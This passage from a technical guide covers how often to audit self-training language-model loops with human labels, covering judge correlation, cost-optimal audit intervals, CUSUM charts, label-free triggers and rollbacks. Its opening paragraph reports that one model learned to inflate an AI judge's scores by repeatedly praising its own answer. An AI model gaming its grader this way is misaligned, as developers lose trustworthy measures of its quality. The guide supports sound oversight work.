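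A second judge that plays no part in training may detect some of the damage. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), scores from the training judge rose quickly, while scores from a stronger judge showed only limited improvement. But another model in that study learned tricks, such as repeatedly praising its own answer, that helped it do well on a benchmark graded by an AI judge, so a second judge needs human correction too.

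### Re-estimating the correlation in each round

The labels that correct the judge also show how useful it still is. Suppose people and the judge grade the same 200 outputs from the current checkpoint:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 162 | 8 |
| People reject | 15 | 15 |

The correlation is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

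*r* = (162 × 15 − 8 × 15) / √(170 × 30 × 177 × 23) = 0.51

This is a rough estimate because only 30 of the outputs are wrong. The true *r* could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by between a tenth and a half.

The developer can use these labels to set the judge's weight for the next round. Setting the weight from earlier labels keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Zhang and colleagues used the previous 60 steps for this, and found that shorter windows suit abrupt changes and longer ones suit gradual changes. The standard error should come from the current round's labels, so that it reflects any fall in *r*.

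An outdated weight reduces precision somewhat. In the example where *r* falls from 0.46 to 0.08, last round's best weight makes the variance about 5% higher than with human labels alone, and giving the judge full weight makes it about a third higher.

Choosing the sample size from an outdated *r* is riskier. If the developer collects only 130 labels because *r* used to be 0.7, but the correlation has since fallen to zero, the power to detect the five-point drop falls from 80% to about 58%. When the judge also filters the training data, it is safer to collect the full 252 labels and use the judge for extra precision. If *r* is still 0.5, the audit can detect a drop of about 4.3 points instead of five. If *r* has fallen to zero, the audit still has close to its planned power.

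## Is it better to audit every round or only some?

Even with a good judge, people still have to label some outputs, and the developer has to decide how often. Frequent small audits catch a sudden collapse sooner than occasional large ones. For slow drift, the timing of audits makes little difference if the developer adds up the evidence across rounds. The best interval depends on what an audit costs, how often declines begin and how much harm each undetected bad round does.

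### The same labels in small or large batches

Suppose the budget covers 200 labels per five rounds, so the developer can label 40 outputs every round or 200 every fifth round. The table shows the average number of rounds until the alarm, counting the round in which the decline starts. Every rule shown averages at least 100 rounds before a false alarm.

| Decline from 90% accuracy | Alarm rule | 40 labels every round | 200 labels every fifth round |
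|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to 20% | Each audit alone | 1 | 3 (at worst 5) |
| Lasting drop of five points | Each audit alone | 15 | 5 |
| Lasting drop of five points | CUSUM | 9 or 10 | 8 |
| Drift of one point per round | CUSUM | 8 or 9 | 8 |

If the developer judges each audit alone, an audit of 40 labels catches a five-point drop about one time in 15, and an audit of 200 catches it about two times in three. With a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence across rounds, small audits are nearly as good as large ones at catching slow declines and much better at catching a collapse.

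This comparison assumes that labels are the only cost. Suppose each audit also costs $500 to set up, because someone has to draw the sample and brief the labellers, and each label costs $4. Five small audits then cost $3,300 and one large audit costs $1,300. For $3,300, the developer could instead label 700 outputs every fifth round.

### A formula for the interval

Let *c* be the cost of one audit, *q* the chance per round that a decline starts, and *L* the loss from each round in which a decline goes undetected. If the developer audits every *h* rounds, the audits cost *c*/*h* per round. A decline is equally likely to start at any point between two audits, so it lasts *h*/2 rounds on average before the next one. Assuming that every audit catches any existing decline,

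average cost per round = *c*/*h* + *qLh*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*h* = √(2*c*/(*qL*))

Suppose an audit costs $1,500 (250 labels at $4, plus $500 for setup), a decline starts in 5% of rounds, and each undetected bad round costs $5,000. The best interval between audits is √(2 × 1,500 / (0.05 × 5,000)) = √12, or about 3.5 rounds.

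| Rounds between audits | Audits, per round | Undetected declines, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $125 | $1,625 |
| 2 | $750 | $250 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $500 | $375 | $875 |
| 4 | $375 | $500 | $875 |
| 5 | $300 | $625 | $925 |
| 10 | $150 | $1,250 | $1,400 |

The total changes slowly near the best interval. Doubling or halving that interval raises the total by only 25%. This helps because *q* and *L* are usually guesses. If the guess for *q* is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, so the total is only 25% higher.

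An audit with 80% power misses one decline in five. A missed decline lasts at least one more interval, so the average decline lasts 0.75*h* rounds instead of 0.5*h*, and the best interval shortens to 2.8 rounds. If 5% of audits of a healthy model also raise a false alarm that leads to a $10,000 investigation, each audit effectively costs $500 more, and the best interval rises again to 3.3 rounds.

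These corrections come from Deeb and Hryniewicz's *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes* (2008). Their formula for factories reduces to the one above if inspections are error-free, the production run is long and repairs cost nothing. The factory formula is approximate, and in their examples it always gave a shorter interval than an exact calculation. In one case the interval was 16% too short, but this reduced the net gain from inspection by less than 1%. The error was more serious when one inspection cost half as much as catching a fault would save. In the example here, an audit costs only 1.5% of what catching a decline would save.

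The chance of a decline may also change during a run. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a thesis on factory inspection, proposes changing the interval whenever the rate of faults shifts. Similarly, a developer who knows that earlier runs collapsed after a certain number of steps could audit more often near that point. If *q* rises from 5% to 20% there, the best interval halves to about 1.7 rounds.

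### When losses compound

The formula assigns the same cost to every undetected bad round. In a self-training loop, a worse model generates worse training data, so the tenth bad round may do far more damage than the first. Suppose the loss starts at a rate of $5,000 per round and doubles with each round that the decline goes undetected.

| Rounds between audits | Total per round, constant loss | Total per round, doubling loss |
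|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,625 | $1,660 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,170 |
| 3 | $875 | $1,350 |
| 4 | $875 | $1,970 |
| 5 | $925 | $3,170 |
| 10 | $1,400 | $53,000 |

The best interval is now about two rounds, or about two and a half if the loss grows by half each round instead of doubling. Nobody knows the true growth rate in advance, but the table shows that auditing too rarely is worse than auditing too often. With compounding losses, auditing every round costs about 40% more than the best schedule, while auditing every fifth round costs nearly three times as much.

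### How factories decide when to inspect

Factories face the same choice when they inspect goods from a machine that may go out of adjustment. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan showed how to choose a control chart's sample size, time between samples and alarm limits together to maximize average net income, an approach called economic design. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) applies a later version to CUSUM charts. Its cost formula includes a fixed cost per sample, a cost per item and the time it takes to get results.

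How often to audit depends largely on the cost of sampling. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) finds that the best interval between samples grows with that cost and becomes arbitrarily short when sampling is free. It also finds that if samples are too far apart, the best decision can be not to start the process. Similarly, a developer who can't afford to audit a self-training loop often enough may do better not to start it.

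Another industrial method is to skip some inspections after a good record. Harold F. Dodge introduced it in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990). In the common version, SkSP-2, inspectors test a sample from every lot until a set number in a row have passed. They then test each further lot with a fixed probability, such as 10%, and return to testing every lot as soon as one fails.

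*Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) simulated this plan for ammunition production. The table shows the results when inspectors began skipping after six clean lots and then tested 10% of lots.

| Quality of the lots | Reduction in testing | Bad lots accepted when testing every lot | Bad lots accepted when skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable | 87% | none to accept | none to accept |
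| Erratic, with no trend | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Gradual trend, with some noise | 37% | 16% | 20% |

Skipping tests works when recent results predict the next one. Boarnet and Powell's own method gives results less weight as they age, so each skipped lot makes the next test more likely. With a strict limit on risk, it reduced testing by 23% in the third case while barely increasing the share of bad lots accepted. But it also failed when quality was erratic. A self-training loop can have ten clean rounds and then collapse, so a good record predicts the next round less reliably than it would for a machine that wears out slowly.

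A developer can also use the latest result to decide how long to wait before the next audit. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) examines charts that work this way. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, apply the idea to CUSUM. Their version lets the score fall below zero instead of resetting it to zero, and skips samples while the score climbs back at a fixed rate.

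In the running example, an audit that finds four errors in 40 lowers the score from zero to −0.44. If the score recovers by 0.15 per round, the developer skips the next three rounds. Three errors would lower the score from zero to −0.90, and the developer would skip six rounds. Six errors would raise it from zero to 0.49, and the developer would audit again in the next round.

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that, in simulations, this method clearly outperforms skipping a preset fraction of samples. A related Bayesian method cut the number of observations by more than half while keeping the delay within 10% of the delay with full sampling. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) proves that, in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare, a developer can skip any fixed fraction of samples before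 the change with no loss in performance. In that limit, gathering enough evidence takes so long that the skipped samples hardly matter.

### Waiting for a label and gathering evidence

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a paper from November 2026, shows what happens when labels are so scarce that the wait does matter. A deployed model receives inputs one at a time, and the developer can pay to learn whether each output was right. While the model is healthy, the developer may label only a fraction *b* of the inputs. Cao proves that if past labels alone determine when to ask for the next one, the worst-case delay is at least approximately

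delay = ln *A* / growth + 1/*b*

*A* sets how rare false alarms must be. The chance of a false alarm within the first *m* inputs can be at most *m*/*A*. Growth is the betting test's growth per label, 0.0122 in the running example. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, even if the developer labels every input after the decline begins. The second is the wait for the next label, because a decline can start just after the previous label.

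With *A* at one million, gathering evidence takes about 1,130 inputs. If the developer labels 1% of inputs, waiting for a label adds 100 inputs. At 0.1%, it adds 1,000 and nearly doubles the delay. With evenly spaced labels, the average wait is about half the worst case, so the interval formula uses *h*/2.

The result is a lower limit for large *A*, with a labelling rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *A*. Nobody knows yet whether any method reaches it. The limit on early false alarms is essential because a guarantee on the average run length isn't enough. Cao's counterexample usually raises an alarm on the first input and otherwise labels everything with a very strict threshold. Its average time to a false alarm is long only because of the rare runs in which it continues past the first input.

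Signals that need no labels can remove the wait. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the method shortens the delay by at least 1/*b* inputs in the mathematical model Cao analyzes.

In a simulation, the delay with this trigger stayed near 1,300 inputs as the label budget shrank, while the delay for the fastest of 12 methods that used only past labels rose from 4,692 to 20,601 inputs. Cao also tested classifiers that had learned to predict income or travel time from Californian census data and were then given data from other US states. On harmful shifts, the best of three label-only methods took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger, and the gap widened as labels became scarcer.

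The trigger failed when the inputs stayed the same. In the hardest such test, with 0.2% of inputs labelled, it failed to detect the rise in errors within 200,000 inputs in all 500 runs. A label-only method missed it in two runs, and a hybrid that split the budget between the two methods missed it in 49.

Harmless shifts caused the opposite problem. Data from Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from the Californian data by similar amounts, but the income classifier's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. In D.C., the trigger led to requests for more than 99.7% of all labels, although the model had improved. The label budget applied only to data like the original, so nothing limited the number of labels requested after a harmless shift.

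### Triggers based on a model's outputs

In a self-training loop, the model can change while the questions stay the same. A trigger based only on the questions would then miss the change. Cao proves that in this situation there is still a wait before a decline is detected, even with methods that use both inputs and past labels.

This doesn't rule out triggers based on outputs. Cao's model is fixed, so its outputs contain no information beyond the inputs. A new checkpoint can answer the same questions differently, and if each question has one correct answer, a program can count the changed answers without labels. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues recorded, a trigger based on the distance between the model's outputs and the original model's would have prompted an audit at once.

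Slow declines are harder to recognise because healthy training changes answers too. In the running example, the round that lowers accuracy by five points changes 12% of the answers, but a round that raises it by five points can change the same share. A trigger based on changed answers could therefore lead to large audits in the most successful rounds, as Cao's trigger did in Washington. The developer can limit this by setting the trigger from the changes seen in earlier healthy rounds and capping the number of labels used in triggered audits. Cao did not test triggers based on outputs, so their value in a self-training loop is an open question.

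### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, a paper from March 2026, use warning signals to decide how many labels to buy and what to do next. Their system, Drift2Act, works as follows:

1. It measures how far recent inputs have moved from a reference set, how uncertain the model has become and, when labels are available, whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy.
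2. If these signals get worse, or if the current estimate of risk is too imprecise, it requests more labels, which it draws uniformly from recent inputs.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the current error rate from those labels.
4. While the bound is at most 20%, the model keeps running, with cheap adjustments if necessary. Above 20%, Drift2Act hands inputs to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier checkpoint or retraining.

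The researchers gave each action a cost: 0.05 units for a label, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for retraining. They tested the system on three streams of images, with labels arriving 50 steps late. These are the results for medical images from a changing series of hospitals:

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Steps to detect | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
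| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

Drift2Act had one violation on one of the other two streams and none on the other. The risk bound improved the response to a decline but did not speed up detection. Since labels took 50 steps to arrive and detection took about 20, the first warnings presumably came from the unlabelled signals. The experiment did not include a version that collected the same number of labels on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell how much the flexible audit size contributed.

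Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, a two-year study of network traffic from 21 types of household device. They found that drift signals were useful for deciding how much traffic to label, but uniform sampling was better for choosing which items to label. The items the drift detector picked covered only part of the new behaviour. The study used labels to retrain a classifier, but random sampling matters even more in an audit.

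### Late labels and rollback points

Human labels may take days to arrive while the loop keeps training. If they arrive two rounds late, every decline lasts at least two more rounds. In the example with constant losses, this costs 5% × 2 × $5,000 = $500 per round, whatever the interval between audits. Getting labels one round sooner would save $250 per round, so a developer who audits every three rounds could justify paying up to $750 more per audit for faster labelling. If losses double each round, a two-round delay makes one round the cheapest whole-number interval between audits. The developer can also pause the loop until the labels arrive, which makes sense when an idle round costs less than the expected damage.

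An alarm is useful only if there is a good checkpoint to return to. The checkpoint just before the alarm is often already damaged, because a CUSUM chart may take nine rounds to detect a five-point drop. A rough estimate of when the decline began is the round after the chart's score was last zero. In the earlier example, the alarm came in round 13 and the score was last zero in round 4, so the estimate is round 5, which is correct.

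The developer therefore needs to keep every checkpoint since the last zero and a record of the data each round generated. After a rollback to round 4, the loop must not train on the outputs of rounds 5 to 13. The estimated start of the decline can be wrong by several rounds, so it is worth running a larger audit on the chosen checkpoint before training resumes. An audit is also worthwhile before any step that is hard to undo, such as deleting old checkpoints or releasing the model to users.

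### A minimum random schedule

Triggers and skipping rules can both leave a loop unaudited for a long time, during which estimates that use no new labels become less reliable. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) prove that the maximum error of their label-free estimate grows in proportion to the time since the last labels, even when the data change only gradually. They request new labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

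Regular checks matter most when a model is getting worse. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied systems that accept a model's decision only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep accepted decisions accurate. In an exploratory analysis, rechecking the threshold in every window of data met that accuracy goal most often when a change had degraded the model.

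A developer can guarantee a minimum number of audits whether or not any trigger fires. Random timing keeps these audits from always coinciding with another regular event, such as a refresh of the training data every fourth round. But if each round has a one in four chance of being audited, any given ten rounds have a 6% chance of passing without an audit, and the average wait from the start of a decline to the next audit is three rounds. Choosing one random round in each block of four cuts the average wait to 1.8 rounds, close to the 1.5 rounds of auditing every fourth round, and limits the longest wait to six.

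This schedule still leaves gaps in which a collapse could go unnoticed, so it helps to add a much smaller check in every round. Ten labels are enough to catch a collapse to 20% accuracy, and they cost $40 if a labeller is already available. If a collapse has a 1% chance of starting in any round and costs $20,000 for each round it goes undetected, the formula gives an interval of √(80/200), or about 0.6 rounds, so the developer should run this check every round.
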